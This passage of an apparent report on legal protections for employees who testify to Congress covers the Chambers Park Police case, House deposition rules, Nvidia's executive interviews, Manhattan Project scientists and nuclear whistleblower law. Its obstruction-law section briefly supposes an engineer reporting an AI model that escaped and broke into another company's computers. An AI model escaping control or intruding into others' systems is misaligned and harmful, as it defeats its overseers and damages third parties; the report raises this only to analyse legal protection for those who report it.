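Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, brought the case that defined "a substantial and specific danger". In late 2003 she told a *Washington Post* reporter and an aide to a House spending subcommittee that her force had too little money and too few officers to keep the public safe. The aide told Chambers's supervisor, Donald Murphy, about their exchange. The newspaper published its article on 2 December, and that evening Murphy ordered her to clear any further interviews. Three days later he put her on leave. The Interior Department dismissed her in July 2004 on six charges, one of which concerned her communications with the aide.

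The Board upheld her dismissal in 2006. It treated her warnings as a policy disagreement, which it thought the law protected only if no reasonable person could defend the policy. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit (2008) rejected this test for warnings about public dangers. Almost any warning about staffing or spending involves a policy choice, so the Board's approach would have protected very few of them.

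The court told the Board to consider instead how likely the harm was, when it might occur and how serious its consequences would be. A harm that could happen only in speculative or improbable conditions should not qualify. A harm expected soon is much more likely to qualify than one in the distant future.

The Board upheld the dismissal again in 2009, and Chambers went back to court. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit applied the factors to what she had told the newspaper. She had said that accidents had increased on a parkway often patrolled by two officers instead of the recommended four. The court held that this disclosure was protected because it identified a place, a cause and a harm that had already happened. Her statement that she had asked for $8 million more was not protected, even though the money would have paid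 for policing.

People who report harm that has already begun can meet the test more easily. The judges said that detailed evidence of impending harm could be enough, so an official does not have to wait for an accident. But a forecast about a new technology may well fail on likelihood or timing. This matters to AI employees because a pending federal bill would use the same phrase. Foster's cost estimates would not have counted as a danger.

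The courts never decided whether Chambers's warnings to the House aide were protected. The charge about those communications failed early because the department had not proved it. Chambers had also warned the aide by email that a staffing crisis could lead to loss of life or the destruction of a monument. The administrative judge who first heard the case did not rule on whether the law protected this email, because Chambers had not shown that she had raised it with the Special Counsel. An employee who leaves a conversation with Congress out of her complaint to the Special Counsel can therefore lose the chance to rely on that conversation.

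Chambers finally won her case before the Merit Systems Protection Board in *Teresa C. Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011). Three charges still stood against her, including that she had disobeyed instructions and bypassed the chain of command. But the incidents behind those two charges took place between March and September 2003, and the department disciplined her for them only after she spoke out, much as Cambrian Railways had done with Hood's old pay sheet. The Board concluded that the department would not have acted against her if she had not made her disclosures, and it cancelled her removal. She returned as chief in January 2011, more than seven years after Murphy had put her on leave, according to Federal News Network's *The unusual case of the Park Police firing* (2011).

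### The Board and the Special Counsel in 2025 and 2026

The Board was able to issue decisions throughout Chambers's case. It needs at least two of its three members to do so, and it had fewer than two between January 2017 and March 2022. Administrative judges kept hearing cases during that time, but employees and agencies that appealed to the full Board had to wait, and about 3,800 cases built up.

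In February 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, and a Democratic member of the Board, Cathy Harris. The law allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Both sued, and judges briefly reinstated them. Dellinger dropped his case in March after an appeals court let his dismissal take effect. The president then gave Dellinger's duties to Jamieson Greer, the United States Trade Representative. In May the Supreme Court allowed Harris's removal while her case continued. Because another member had retired, her removal again left the Board with too few members to decide appeals, while mass dismissals of federal workers were bringing it thousands of new cases.

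The Senate confirmed a second member in October 2025, which allowed the Board to issue decisions again. The Board began 2026 with two members, so one departure would have halted its decisions. In December 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the president could dismiss Board members without cause. This makes the Board less reliable at protecting officials who tell Congress something the president wanted to withhold.

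## Questioning staff apart from their superiors

Noelle Metting's managers sat beside her while she briefed congressional staff about radiation research, and they accused her of lobbying as soon as the staff left. Committees can question employees without their superiors present, and they don't need a new law to do it. The House of Representatives has kept employers' lawyers out of some of its private sessions since the 1980s. An employee can speak more freely without her superiors in the room, but her employer can still punish her afterwards.

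### Why a superior's presence matters

An employee questioned in front of her manager may leave out whatever reflects badly on the organisation, even if the manager says nothing, because the manager influences her pay and promotion. An employer's lawyer has much the same effect and may also interrupt. In its *Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024), the House Judiciary Committee complained that lawyers for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, repeatedly interrupted private interviews with the agency's staff and told them not to answer questions on several topics. This is one side's account, from a Republican-led committee that was investigating an agency led by a Democrat.

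An engineer questioned alone may misremember a test or not know that another team has fixed a fault. A manager in the room could correct her on the spot, but a committee can get the same correction by questioning the manager later, which also gives it two accounts to compare.

### Panels, interviews and subpoenas

The simplest method is to put staff and managers on separate panels at the same hearing. The House Transportation Committee did this on 3 April 2008, when it examined how the Federal Aviation Administration oversaw Southwest Airlines. Safety inspectors, including Bobby Boutris and Douglas Peters, testified on a different panel from the agency's senior safety officials. Boutris described how a supervisor had let the airline keep flying aircraft that were overdue for crack inspections. Peters said that a manager had warned him about jeopardising his own career and his wife's. However,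 the hearing was public, so their superiors could still listen to their testimony.

A private interview solves that problem. In the spring of 2023, two investigators from the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority, voluntarily spoke to the House Ways and Means Committee in interviews about the tax affairs of Hunter Biden, the president's son. One had led the case and the other had supervised him. On 19 July they testified in public to the Oversight Committee. Nobody from the tax authority's leadership or the Justice Department was on the panel. According to the House Judiciary Committee, they said that the department had let the time limit for some charges expire, withheld evidence from them and stopped them asking witnesses about the president. David Weiss, the prosecutor in charge, later told the House that nobody had blocked his decisions. Like engineers, the two men knew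 details of their work that their superiors were unlikely to volunteer.

The two sides usually negotiate over who may attend a voluntary interview. Stern (2024), a former lawyer for the House, describes several such bargains in *This Interbranch Dispute Is About More Than Deposition Procedure*. In 1980 the White House counsel agreed to keep his office out of Senate interviews with White House staff about President Carter's brother, to avoid any appearance of collusion. Ten years later the Justice Department agreed that its lawyers would stay away while a House committee interviewed its employees about a contract with the software company Inslaw. When the committee decided to put some of the employees under oath, the department objected to the absence of its lawyers. It gave way after the committee replied that if it issued subpoenas instead, House rules would allow the witnesses only personal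 lawyers.

A friendly subpoena can therefore give a witness an excuse to attend and, in the House, move the conversation from an interview, which the employer may negotiate to attend, to a deposition, which it has no right to attend. An engineer who wants to talk but fears her company's lawyer has a good reason to ask for such a subpoena. But at a deposition she may refuse to answer a question only to preserve a privilege, such as the confidentiality of her lawyer's advice, and she can't leave when the questions turn to her own mistakes.

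The Senate has no general rule about witnesses' lawyers, so each committee makes its own. Stern notes that the Commerce and Homeland Security committees let government lawyers represent officials unless the chair finds a conflict of interest, in which case the official may bring only a personal lawyer. A frightened official would therefore have to persuade the chair that a conflict exists, possibly before telling the committee anything.

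The Netherlands and Germany have standing arrangements for hearing from officials without their superiors. Committees of the Dutch House of Representatives invite civil servants to technical briefings to explain the facts behind a policy without the minister present. The civil servants need the minister's permission to attend, and they leave political argument to the minister. In Germany, the law on parliamentary control of the intelligence services lets their staff write directly to the Bundestag's oversight panel about official matters and internal abuses. The services may not discipline or disadvantage them for doing so. The panel sends each complaint to the government for comment, but it should reveal the writer's name only if necessary to establish the facts. The German arrangement would suit a worried engineer better, since she could raise her concern without waiting for an invitation,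 but neither arrangement covers private companies.

### The House deposition rule

The House has the most detailed American rule on who may be present when a witness is questioned. For the 119th Congress, which began in January 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Regulations for the Use of Deposition Authority* allow a witness to bring "two designated personal, nongovernmental attorneys to advise them of their rights". The only other people who may attend are members, an official reporter and committee staff chosen by the chair or the senior minority member. The regulations add, "Other persons, including government agency personnel, may not attend." This excludes agency counsel, who represent the department rather than the witness, as well as the witness's manager, company executives and press officers.

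The majority and the minority take turns questioning the witness in rounds of up to an hour each. Her lawyers may object briefly, but preserving a privilege is the only reason they may tell her not to answer. The chair can overrule them and order her to answer. If she still refuses, she may face sanctions unless the committee reverses the chair's ruling.

The House Judiciary Committee traces this practice to the 1980s and 1990s, when the House let a few temporary committees take depositions and those committees admitted personal lawyers but not agency ones. The House began giving standing committees the power to take depositions in 2007. In 2023 it wrote the ban on agency counsel into the rules package it adopts at the start of each Congress. Both parties have used the ban. The House Rules Committee also required "personal, nongovernmental" lawyers in 2021 and 2022, when Democrats held the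 majority. By 2024, House committees had questioned more than 175 executive branch witnesses without agency lawyers present.

A committee can still give up this protection in a settlement. In April 2023 the Judiciary Committee wanted to question Mark Pomerantz, a former prosecutor in the office of Manhattan district attorney Alvin Bragg. Bragg went to court to stop the deposition, and the two sides settled when the committee agreed that one of his deputies could attend along with Pomerantz's own lawyers, according to Above the Law (2023). Under the same agreement, a current employee would have had to testify in front of her employer's representative, and the committee could have agreed to this without asking her.

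### The Justice Department's 2019 opinion

In May 2019 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the House could not constitutionally exclude agency counsel. The dispute involved two officials of President Trump's first administration. The House Oversight Committee wanted to ask John Gore, a senior Justice Department lawyer, about the decision to put a citizenship question on the 2020 census, and Carl Kline, who had run the White House personnel security office, about that office's handling of security clearances.

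The Office of Legal Counsel's *Attempted Exclusion of Agency Counsel from Congressional Depositions of Agency Employees* (2019) assumes that an official who testifies about her work is disclosing the executive branch's information rather than her own. The president may withhold some of that information under executive privilege, which protects matters such as internal deliberations and national security. The official and her personal lawyer might both fail to recognise a question about privileged information, and the lawyer's duty is to her, not to the president. The office concluded that only an agency lawyer in the room could protect the privilege, and that the president has a separate power to supervise what his subordinates tell Congress. It therefore considered a subpoena invalid if it required an official to come without agency counsel, and held that nobody could punish her for ignoring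 it.

The committee had argued that the Constitution lets each house make its own rules of procedure. The office answered that a house cannot use its rules to override the president's powers. It also rejected the committee's offer to let agency lawyers wait in a separate room, because Gore and Kline would still have had to decide for themselves when to ask for a break. It pointed out that agency lawyers routinely attend voluntary interviews, and it saw no reason to believe their presence kept legitimate information from a committee.

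The House gave its fullest reply in the 2024 motion, which distinguished the duty to appear from the duty to answer. An official who receives a valid subpoena must appear, it argued, and can then claim privilege question by question. The department can protect its secrets in other ways, such as preparing her beforehand or sending her a letter that lists the subjects she may not discuss. The department had done nearly the same with Lesley Wolf, a prosecutor who had worked on the Hunter Biden case. It authorised her to discuss only certain topics, and she gave an interview with no agency lawyer present. She had left the department by then, but the 2019 opinion treated former employees the same as current ones.

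Stern, too, finds the opinion unpersuasive. The office cited no right for government lawyers to sit in whenever an official testifies in court, and grand jury witnesses cannot bring even their own lawyers into the room. He adds that since 1955 a House rule has let witnesses at investigative hearings bring "their own counsel", and that to his knowledge the executive branch has never challenged it for leaving out agency lawyers. He also sees tension between the opinion and federal whistleblower laws. By the opinion's logic, an official could hardly use her right under the Act of 1912 to give Congress information unless a government lawyer was listening.

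The House has the stronger argument on attendance. Its case on privilege is weaker, because its own regulations let the chair overrule a claim of privilege and threaten the witness with sanctions. In a voluntary interview, Gore had already answered every question except those about confidential deliberations, and the committee subpoenaed him to get those answers. It was trying to get around the department's lawyers, and nothing suggests that Gore was afraid of them.

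The opinion depends entirely on the president's constitutional powers, so a private company cannot rely on it. An AI developer may claim privilege for some communications with its lawyers, but it has no constitutional right to supervise what its engineers tell Congress.

### The witnesses caught in the dispute

Gore and Kline did what their superiors told them. The attorney general decided that Gore would not attend his deposition without a department lawyer, so Gore stayed away. The White House told Kline not to go to his deposition either. The committee then accepted a voluntary interview with Kline on 1 May 2019. A White House lawyer attended and told him not to answer some of the questions.

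Other officials took the risk of testifying. In the autumn of 2019 the House opened an impeachment inquiry into whether Trump had withheld military aid to put pressure on Ukraine. On 1 November the Office of Legal Counsel extended its opinion to the depositions in that inquiry. On 16 November Mark Sandy, a career official at the White House budget office, obeyed a subpoena and testified in private without an agency lawyer, although his office had told him not to. His political superiors had refused to appear. Sandy said that one of them, Michael Duffey, had taken over his authority to approve the release of the money. Sandy had questioned whether the delay was legal, and two colleagues who had voiced frustration about it had since resigned. His testimony described in detail how the budget office worked, and specialists like him seldom speak for their departments in public.

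In 2023 a Republican committee tried to enforce the rule against a Democratic administration, which relied on the opinion from Trump's first term. The committee allowed witnesses at voluntary interviews to bring a personal lawyer or an agency lawyer but not both, according to the Washington Examiner. The night before FBI agent Elvis Chan's scheduled interview, the department announced that its lawyer would attend as well as his own. The committee then subpoenaed Chan for a deposition and sued him when he did not appear, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans sue FBI agent for bucking censorship investigation*.

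The committee also sued Mark Daly and Jack Morgan, two Justice Department tax lawyers who had worked on the Hunter Biden case. Both had said they had no personal objection to testifying. According to the Levin Center's *House Judiciary Committee v. Daly*, the department ordered them not to, partly because its lawyers could not attend and partly because the criminal case was still open. So they had to choose between disobeying their employer and being sued.

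Judge Ana Reyes called the lawsuit a "bad, bad case" for both sides and made them calculate what their "grudge match" had cost. The total was more than $443,000, according to Roll Call's *House dismisses lawsuit over Judiciary Committee subpoenas* (2025). In October 2024 she paused the case until after the election so that neither side would "have to cry uncle" (Roll Call's *Judge pauses court fight over House committee subpoenas* (2024)). The committee dropped the suit in May 2025, before she had ruled on the deposition rule. Officials who receive a House subpoena and a contrary order from their department still have no court ruling on which to obey.

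### When the company pays the lawyer

The deposition rule is weaker against companies than its wording suggests. It requires "personal" lawyers but does not specify who may pay them. If an engineer's employer finds and pays for her lawyer, that lawyer can attend the deposition even though the company's own lawyers cannot.

This is lawful and sometimes generous, since few engineers can easily afford a Washington lawyer. American rules of professional conduct let a lawyer take money from someone other than the client if the client agrees, the payer does not interfere and the lawyer keeps the client's confidences. The Office of Legal Counsel has similarly said that when a department pays for an official's private lawyer, the lawyer's duties are to the official. But a lawyer who hopes for more work from the company has a reason not to upset it. The engineer may also hold back because she suspects,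 even wrongly, that her manager will hear what she says.

The conflict is worse if one lawyer represents both the engineer and the company. The engineer wants to explain that the company's monitoring is too weak, while the company would prefer her to stick to the facts of one incident. Anything relevant that she tells the shared lawyer will ordinarily reach the company. If their interests clash openly, the lawyer may have to drop one or both of them, perhaps the day before the deposition. If the lawyer acts only for the company, the privilege over the engineer's conversation with the lawyer belongs to the company, which can reveal what she said. Careful company lawyers warn employees about this before questioning them.

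Bad advice from such a lawyer would be hard to detect, because lawyers tell nearly every witness to answer only the question, not to guess and to say so if she can't remember. That advice protects the witness from mistakes, but it also protects the company by discouraging her from volunteering a forecast that nobody thought to ask for. A committee could reduce the problem by asking who is paying the lawyer and by giving the witness time to find another. Some whistleblower organisations represent employees for free.

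### Nvidia's two interviews

Two House committees questioned Jensen Huang on 1 December 2026 and heard Nvidia's top lawyer on a later day. Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, by the committees' count in the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026).

The next day the committees asked Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, many of the same questions over about nine hours. Brian Mast, a Republican chairman, said afterwards that Teter "knew all the answers", according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Huang's testimony in widening inquiry*. The other chairman, John Moolenaar, answered yes when reporters asked whether Teter had contradicted Huang.

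They disagreed most clearly about who made sure Nvidia obeyed the export rules. Huang told the committees that Teter was in charge of compliance, and Teter told them he was not. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, concluded that nobody was really in charge. Teter also revealed that a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer under investigation over smuggled chips, had asked Huang for a job at Nvidia. Teter had strongly advised Huang against hiring her, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO admits sexual relationship with Chinese businesswoman who sought senior post*. Meeks called it "unbelievable" that Huang had not mentioned the request in his own interview.

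If the two men had been questioned together, Teter would have had to contradict his chief executive to his face, or Huang could have turned to him for the answer. The committees probably learned more by separating them. These accounts of what Teter said come from lawmakers who were already angry with Huang, though the lawmakers belong to both parties.

The separation was far from complete. Nvidia published Huang's opening remarks as his session began, and that evening members told the press much of what he had said, according to KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). Teter could have read all this before he was questioned. Investigators who want to test two accounts against each other would do better to question both people on the same day, or to disclose nothing between the sessions.

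Both men were also very senior. Teter could expect the committees to ask about his own conduct, so he had reasons to be forthcoming regardless of who else was in the room. His frankness is poor evidence of what an engineer several levels below him would say. House investigators had questioned Boeing employees in private during their inquiry into the 737 MAX airliner, but Nvidia's engineers did not take part in these two sessions.

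### What obstruction law punishes

The two federal criminal provisions that seem most likely to help a dismissed witness are sections 1505 and 1513(e) of title 18 of the United States Code. Section 1505 punishes anyone who "corruptly", or by threats or force, obstructs or tries to obstruct an inquiry by either house of Congress or a congressional committee. The maximum penalty is normally five years in prison. A manager who threatens to dismiss an engineer if she answers a committee's questions could well be guilty. If he says nothing beforehand and dismisses her after she has testified, the case is much harder, because the section does not mention retaliation. A prosecutor would have to show that the manager was trying to influence an ongoing inquiry, for example by frightening her colleagues.

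Committees can also use the section against witnesses. In November 2025 the House Judiciary Committee (2025) asked the attorney general to consider charges against Thomas Windom, a former prosecutor, for his conduct during his deposition. An engineer who follows a company-paid lawyer's advice to be unhelpful could face a similar request for charges.

Section 1513(e) prohibits retaliation, expressly including interference with a person's job, and carries a maximum penalty of ten years in prison. But it protects only someone who gave a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal crime. The statute defines law enforcement officers as federal officials with authority to investigate or prosecute offences, which does not obviously include a senator or a committee lawyer. The engineer who tells a House committee about an escaped model would probably meet neither condition,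 since she did not go to a law enforcement officer and may have had no crime to report. If she had told the FBI that the model had broken into another company's computers, the section could apply.

Another part of section 1513 protects witnesses at congressional proceedings from reprisals, but only from physical injury, property damage and threats of either. Firing a witness for testifying to Congress is therefore not a crime under this section. Neither section 1505 nor section 1513(e) lets a fired witness sue for lost pay.

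### What a closed room cannot hide

A private session keeps a witness's testimony secret, at least for a while, but seldom hides the fact that she attended. Under House regulations, every committee member normally receives three days' written notice of a deposition, and reporters wait in the corridors. The engineer also has to explain her absence from work, and if only five people knew about the escaped model, her employer can guess what she said.

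What she says may also become public soon. The committees released the nearly 300-page transcript of Huang's interview three days after he gave it. After a House deposition, the witness may review the transcript and propose corrections but cannot block its release. The chair and the senior minority member consult about the release, and if either objects, the committee decides.

Alexander Vindman, an army officer on the staff of the National Security Council, gave a closed deposition in the Ukraine inquiry on 29 October 2019. Newspapers had published his opening statement the night before, and photographers were waiting when he arrived. He testified in public three weeks later. In February 2020, two days after the Senate acquitted Trump, the White House had him escorted from the building and sent him back to the army. Trump called him insubordinate. The closed session did not protect Vindman,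 but because he had also testified in public, nobody can tell whether he would have lost his post for the closed session alone.

The deposition regulations set no penalty for an employer who retaliates. If a company dismissed the engineer after her deposition, the committee could summon the company's chief executive, publish the engineer's evidence or refer the matter to prosecutors, but it could not order the company to reinstate her.

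## Nuclear scientists and engineers

Since 1978, the Secretary of Labor has been able to make a nuclear company reinstate a dismissed engineer, which a House committee cannot do. The law that gives the Secretary this power now also protects engineers who testify to Congress about proposed nuclear legislation. The physicists who lobbied over the first atomic energy law in 1945 had no such protection, and neither did three General Electric engineers who resigned and then testified about reactor safety in 1976.

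### What the Army forbade

The Army ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, and kept its scientists from learning much about each other's work. According to CERN Courier, it ordered the younger scientists at the Chicago laboratory to meet only in twos and threes, but they held seminars anyway.

In July 1945 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist in Chicago, drafted a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb against Japan. Szilard writes in *Reminiscences* that the Army accused him of breaching secrecy by revealing in the petition that a bomb existed, although he had circulated it among people who were building one. After Hiroshima he declared the petition declassified, but General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, wanted it made secret again. An intelligence officer suggested this was because readers might conclude that there had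 been dissension among the scientists. Szilard complained that the Army's definition of "secret" included information that might harm the government's prestige. Under that definition, the rule was closer to a non-disparagement agreement than to a ban on revealing bomb designs.

When the war ended, the Army asked the scientists not to discuss the bomb in public. They agreed, assuming that the government was negotiating with other countries. Colonel Kenneth Nichols flew to Chicago and told a group of physicists to wait until Congress had a bill on atomic energy, when everyone would have a chance to testify.

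At its hearing on 9 October 1945, the House Military Affairs Committee heard from the Secretary of War, Groves and two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, according to Drueding (2004) in *The Natural Business of a Scientist*. All four supported the bill, and the committee closed the hearing the same day. Also that day, Arthur Compton, who had led the Chicago work, told his former staff that the real reason for the request was that the War Department had wanted to get its bill through Congress "without unnecessary discussions".

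### How the physicists reached Congress

The May-Johnson bill, named after its sponsors in the House and Senate, would have given a part-time commission control of almost everything to do with atomic energy. An administrator would have handled the commission's daily work. Drueding notes that the bill neither required nor barred a military officer in that post, but many scientists expected one. Anyone who broke the commission's security rules could have faced ten years in prison.

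Szilard first went to the newspapers. He would not let them name him or Compton, because he regarded what Compton had said as confidential. The *Chicago Tribune* therefore refused the story, but the *Chicago Sun* put it on the front page. He later thought he should have let both papers use his name.

Szilard then went to Washington with Edward Condon, a physicist and associate director of research at the electrical company Westinghouse. Neither knew how Congress worked. Robert Lamb, who advised a trade union federation on legislation, read the bill and sent them to two sympathetic congressmen. One, Chet Holifield, sat on the Military Affairs Committee and took them to see its chairman, Andrew May. May was unimpressed and announced that he would not reopen the hearing just because Condon and Szilard had asked him to.

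By then, loud protests by scientists at Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had drawn the interest of the press. So many officials wanted to hear from the two physicists that the pair made cabinet members wait one day for an appointment, senators two and congressmen three. *Introduction of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (Garisto, 2021) reports that by the end of October the four main Manhattan Project sites had agreed to send people to meet senators three times a week. Most of these people were in their twenties and thirties, and they briefed congressional staff as well as members, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reinvention and Renewal*.

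Their seniors disapproved. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, and two other leading physicists signed a telegram praising the bill as the product of experienced people. Compton wrote to his brother that "some of our scientific boys" had confused matters by airing their views with congressmen (Drueding). TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. They had little need to, because they could argue about who should control atomic research, and how harshly the law should punish a careless physicist, without revealing anything about the bomb.

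May gave way and reopened the hearing for one more day. His committee telephoned Szilard at about six in the evening and asked him to testify the next morning, so he worked through the night on his statement. Another physicist, Herbert Anderson, also testified. Compton and Oppenheimer appeared at the War Department's request, though Szilard thought neither man liked the bill. Harold Urey, who had won a Nobel Prize, was ready to testify too, but May did not call him. After Szilard finished, May remarked that Szilard had used up two and a half hours of the committee's time.

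### The Senate hearings and the Act of 1946

The Senate gave the scientists a better hearing. Its special committee, chaired by Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, began taking evidence in late November. The printed hearings of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) list Condon as scientific adviser and James Newman as special assistant. Newman had previously worked in the White House office that was supposed to steer the May-Johnson bill through Congress, where he had told Szilard and Condon that he didn't think it was a good bill either. The committee therefore had two advisers who could judge whether a witness's testimony was sound.

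Leviero reported in *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea* that an Army captain took notes while Szilard testified on 10 December. After Szilard told the senators that the Army's secrecy had delayed the bomb by 18 months, McMahon suggested that the captain get a transcript for Groves, who might want to reply. Szilard declined to discuss the cost of atomic power in detail in public, and the committee put off several other subjects until it could meet in private.

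Szilard's forecasts were uneven. He and the younger scientists tried hard to persuade lawmakers that Russia could build a bomb within five years, while Bush, Conant and Compton thought it might take 15. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, less than four years after the hearings. But Szilard also expected atomic power to be cheaper than coal within ten years, and it was not. Nobody can tell at the time which forecasts will prove right, so a committee that wants the accurate ones has to put up with the wrong ones too.

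The May-Johnson bill never reached the floor of the House, and Truman had withdrawn his support by the end of November. The scientists had some luck, because the bill belonged more to the War Department than to the president, and other officials resented how the department had handled it. Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, complained that he had been given half a day to read it.

McMahon introduced his own bill on 20 December. It was designed to keep the military from controlling atomic energy, supported the spread of scientific information and required full-time commissioners. Groves objected to the full-time commissioners, the small military role and what he saw as weak security, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. After a spy scandal broke in February 1946, Congress tightened the secrecy provisions. The Atomic Energy Act that Truman signed on 1 August created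 a civilian commission, as the scientists had wanted, but they largely lost the argument about secrecy. The act restricted data about atomic weapons and materials, whoever had produced it, and allowed the death penalty for passing it on with intent to injure the United States. The heaviest prison sentence in the May-Johnson bill was 30 years, according to Drueding.

### Reprisals through security clearances

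Szilard does not seem to have lost his post over any of this. He worked for the University of Chicago, whose head, Robert Hutchins, had helped him from the start, and after Hiroshima anyone would have found it awkward to dismiss a famous physicist for talking to senators. The Act of 1912, which gives civil servants the right to inform Congress, would have been little help to employees of universities and contractors.

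From 1947, scientists who had joined the campaign or other left-wing causes found it harder to get the security clearances they needed for their work, according to Drueding. Condon, who had left Westinghouse to run the National Bureau of Standards, was accused of associating with spies and struggled for years with the House Committee on Un-American Activities. The committee never proved anything against him, but he remained under suspicion for the rest of his career. These may have been reprisals, though it is hard to tell whether Condon's lobbying or his politics was the cause. No employment law protects a witness from being pursued by a committee of Congress.

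### Three engineers leave General Electric

Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, all middle managers with many years in the industry, resigned from General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California, in February 1976. Hubbard had designed control rooms, Minor had been responsible for safety and control systems, and Bridenbaugh had led an industry group reviewing the devices that contain radiation in an accident. TIME's *The San Jose Three* quotes Minor's resignation letter, which called reactors and nuclear weapons "a serious danger to the future of all life on this planet".

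Minor said that a fire the previous March at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had convinced him that some safety systems were inadequate. Before the fire, he had believed that he and his colleagues had "built in overkill". All three were also upset by plans to sell reactors to Israel, Egypt and South Africa, and by India's test of a nuclear device.

John Pastore, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, invited them to testify on 18 February. The setting was less friendly than the invitation suggests. In his column *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader calls Pastore the Senate's leading booster of atomic power for two decades. The three engineers told the committee that so many defects had built up in the design, construction and operation of nuclear plants that an accident was certain, and only the time and place were in doubt. Three years later a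 reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, not a General Electric design, partly melted down.

The company's reply was more about the engineers than the reactors. The engineers said they had told their superiors about their doubts, but a company spokesman insisted that they had never mentioned "any broad concern about their work or about nuclear power". TIME pointed out that they had offered no new arguments to explain their change of mind, and that all three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a California group that taught reverence for life. Bridenbaugh admitted that its classes might have "sensitized" them to the hazards. This explains why they changed their minds when they did, but it has no bearing on whether the safety systems worked.

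Robert Pollard, an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had also resigned over safety and was due to testify at the same hearing. Before the hearing, Nader wrote that Pastore was demanding that the commission answer its critics' charges. Afterwards, the committee also pressed the commission's outside safety advisers. In *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony*, Moeller (1976) answered written questions, the first of which was whether there was any limit on the number or type of unresolved matters.

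The engineers had an obvious reason to resign, since they planned to work full time for a California referendum to restrict new reactors and could hardly have done so while General Electric was paying them to help sell reactors. Voters rejected the measure in June by about two to one. Even if the engineers had only wanted to answer Pastore's questions and return to San Jose, no federal employment law clearly protected them. Resigning also helped their credibility because, as TIME acknowledged, no one doubted their sincerity. However, it left Congress with three former insiders who could describe what they had seen but could no longer find out what happened next.

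### The protection added in 1978 and widened in 1992

In 1978 Congress added an employee protection section to the Energy Reorganization Act. It protected nuclear workers who started, testified in or helped with a proceeding under the nuclear safety laws. Courts disagreed about whether it also protected workers who had complained only to their managers. Congress settled the question in 1992 by expressly protecting employees who tell their employer about an alleged violation, or who refuse to take part in an unlawful practice after telling the employer that it is illegal.

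The 1992 changes to section 5851 of title 42 of the U.S. Code (*The Public Health and Welfare*) also covered testimony to Congress. The section protects employees who testify to Congress, or in federal or state proceedings, about "any provision (or proposed provision)" of the Energy Reorganization Act or the Atomic Energy Act.

The words in brackets protect advice on a law that does not yet exist. An engineer who tells a committee that a draft safety rule is too weak doesn't have to show that her employer has broken the present one. She also doesn't have to identify a substantial and specific danger, as Teresa Chambers of the Park Police did. Her evidence can consist entirely of forecasts and professional judgement, which is roughly what Szilard gave the House in 1945.

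An employee who suffers a reprisal can complain to the Labor Department, which can order the company to reinstate her with back pay and compensation. The 1992 changes made these complaints easier to win by adopting the contributing-factor test. Since 2005 she has been able to take the case to federal court if the department has not decided it within a year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can separately fine a plant operator that retaliates, though the employee gets none of the money.

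### What the nuclear law leaves out

The clause on testimony covers only two statutes and proposals to change them. If an engineer testified about a free-standing bill on exporting reactors, her employer could argue that she was not discussing a proposed provision of either Act. The section would not protect the engineer whose AI model escaped. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, describes it as one of many laws that Congress has written for a single industry or sector, and each of them leaves out people who work elsewhere.

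Employees have 180 days to file a complaint. The limit was originally 30 days, and Vera English, a laboratory technician at a General Electric nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, missed it. In 1984 she complained to the company and the regulator about radioactive spills that her colleagues had failed to clean up. When nothing changed, she left one contaminated table as she had found it, marked the spots with red tape and later showed them to her supervisor. General Electric accused her of knowingly failing to clean up contamination, moved her to other work and fired her that July. A Labor Department judge found that the company had retaliated. But the Secretary of Labor threw out her complaint because she had filed it in August, more than 30 days after the company told her in May that its decision was final. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the federal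 law did not stop her from suing under state law.

Her red tape also shows a problem with another exception. The section does not protect an employee who deliberately violates the nuclear safety laws unless the employer told her to. The exception is reasonable, because nobody should be able to sabotage a plant and then claim to be a whistleblower. But if an employee leaves a hazard in place to prove that it exists, it lets her employer argue that she caused the violation herself.

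The wording about testimony creates more trouble for someone briefing Congress. The clause applies to an employee who has "testified". Another clause covers someone who is "about to testify", but only in a proceeding under the nuclear statutes, and a congressional hearing is not such a proceeding. An employer could exploit this gap by dismissing an engineer the day before she was due to appear, much as a British employer could under the Act of 1892.

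A conversation with a senator or a committee staffer may not count as testimony. Section 5851 ends with a broader clause that protects people who assist in any other action to carry out the purposes of the nuclear laws. A judge might well decide that this covers a warning to committee staff about a dangerous reactor. It less clearly covers an engineer's advice over lunch about how to redraft a bill, though the same advice would be protected at a hearing. Civil servants have the opposite problem, because the Act of 1912 covers their informal conversations with Congress but does not let them sue. If section 5851 had existed in 1945, it would have covered Szilard's two and a half hours before May's committee, but perhaps not the weeks of meetings with senators and officials that did more to stop the bill.

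## Engineers at spaceflight and aviation companies

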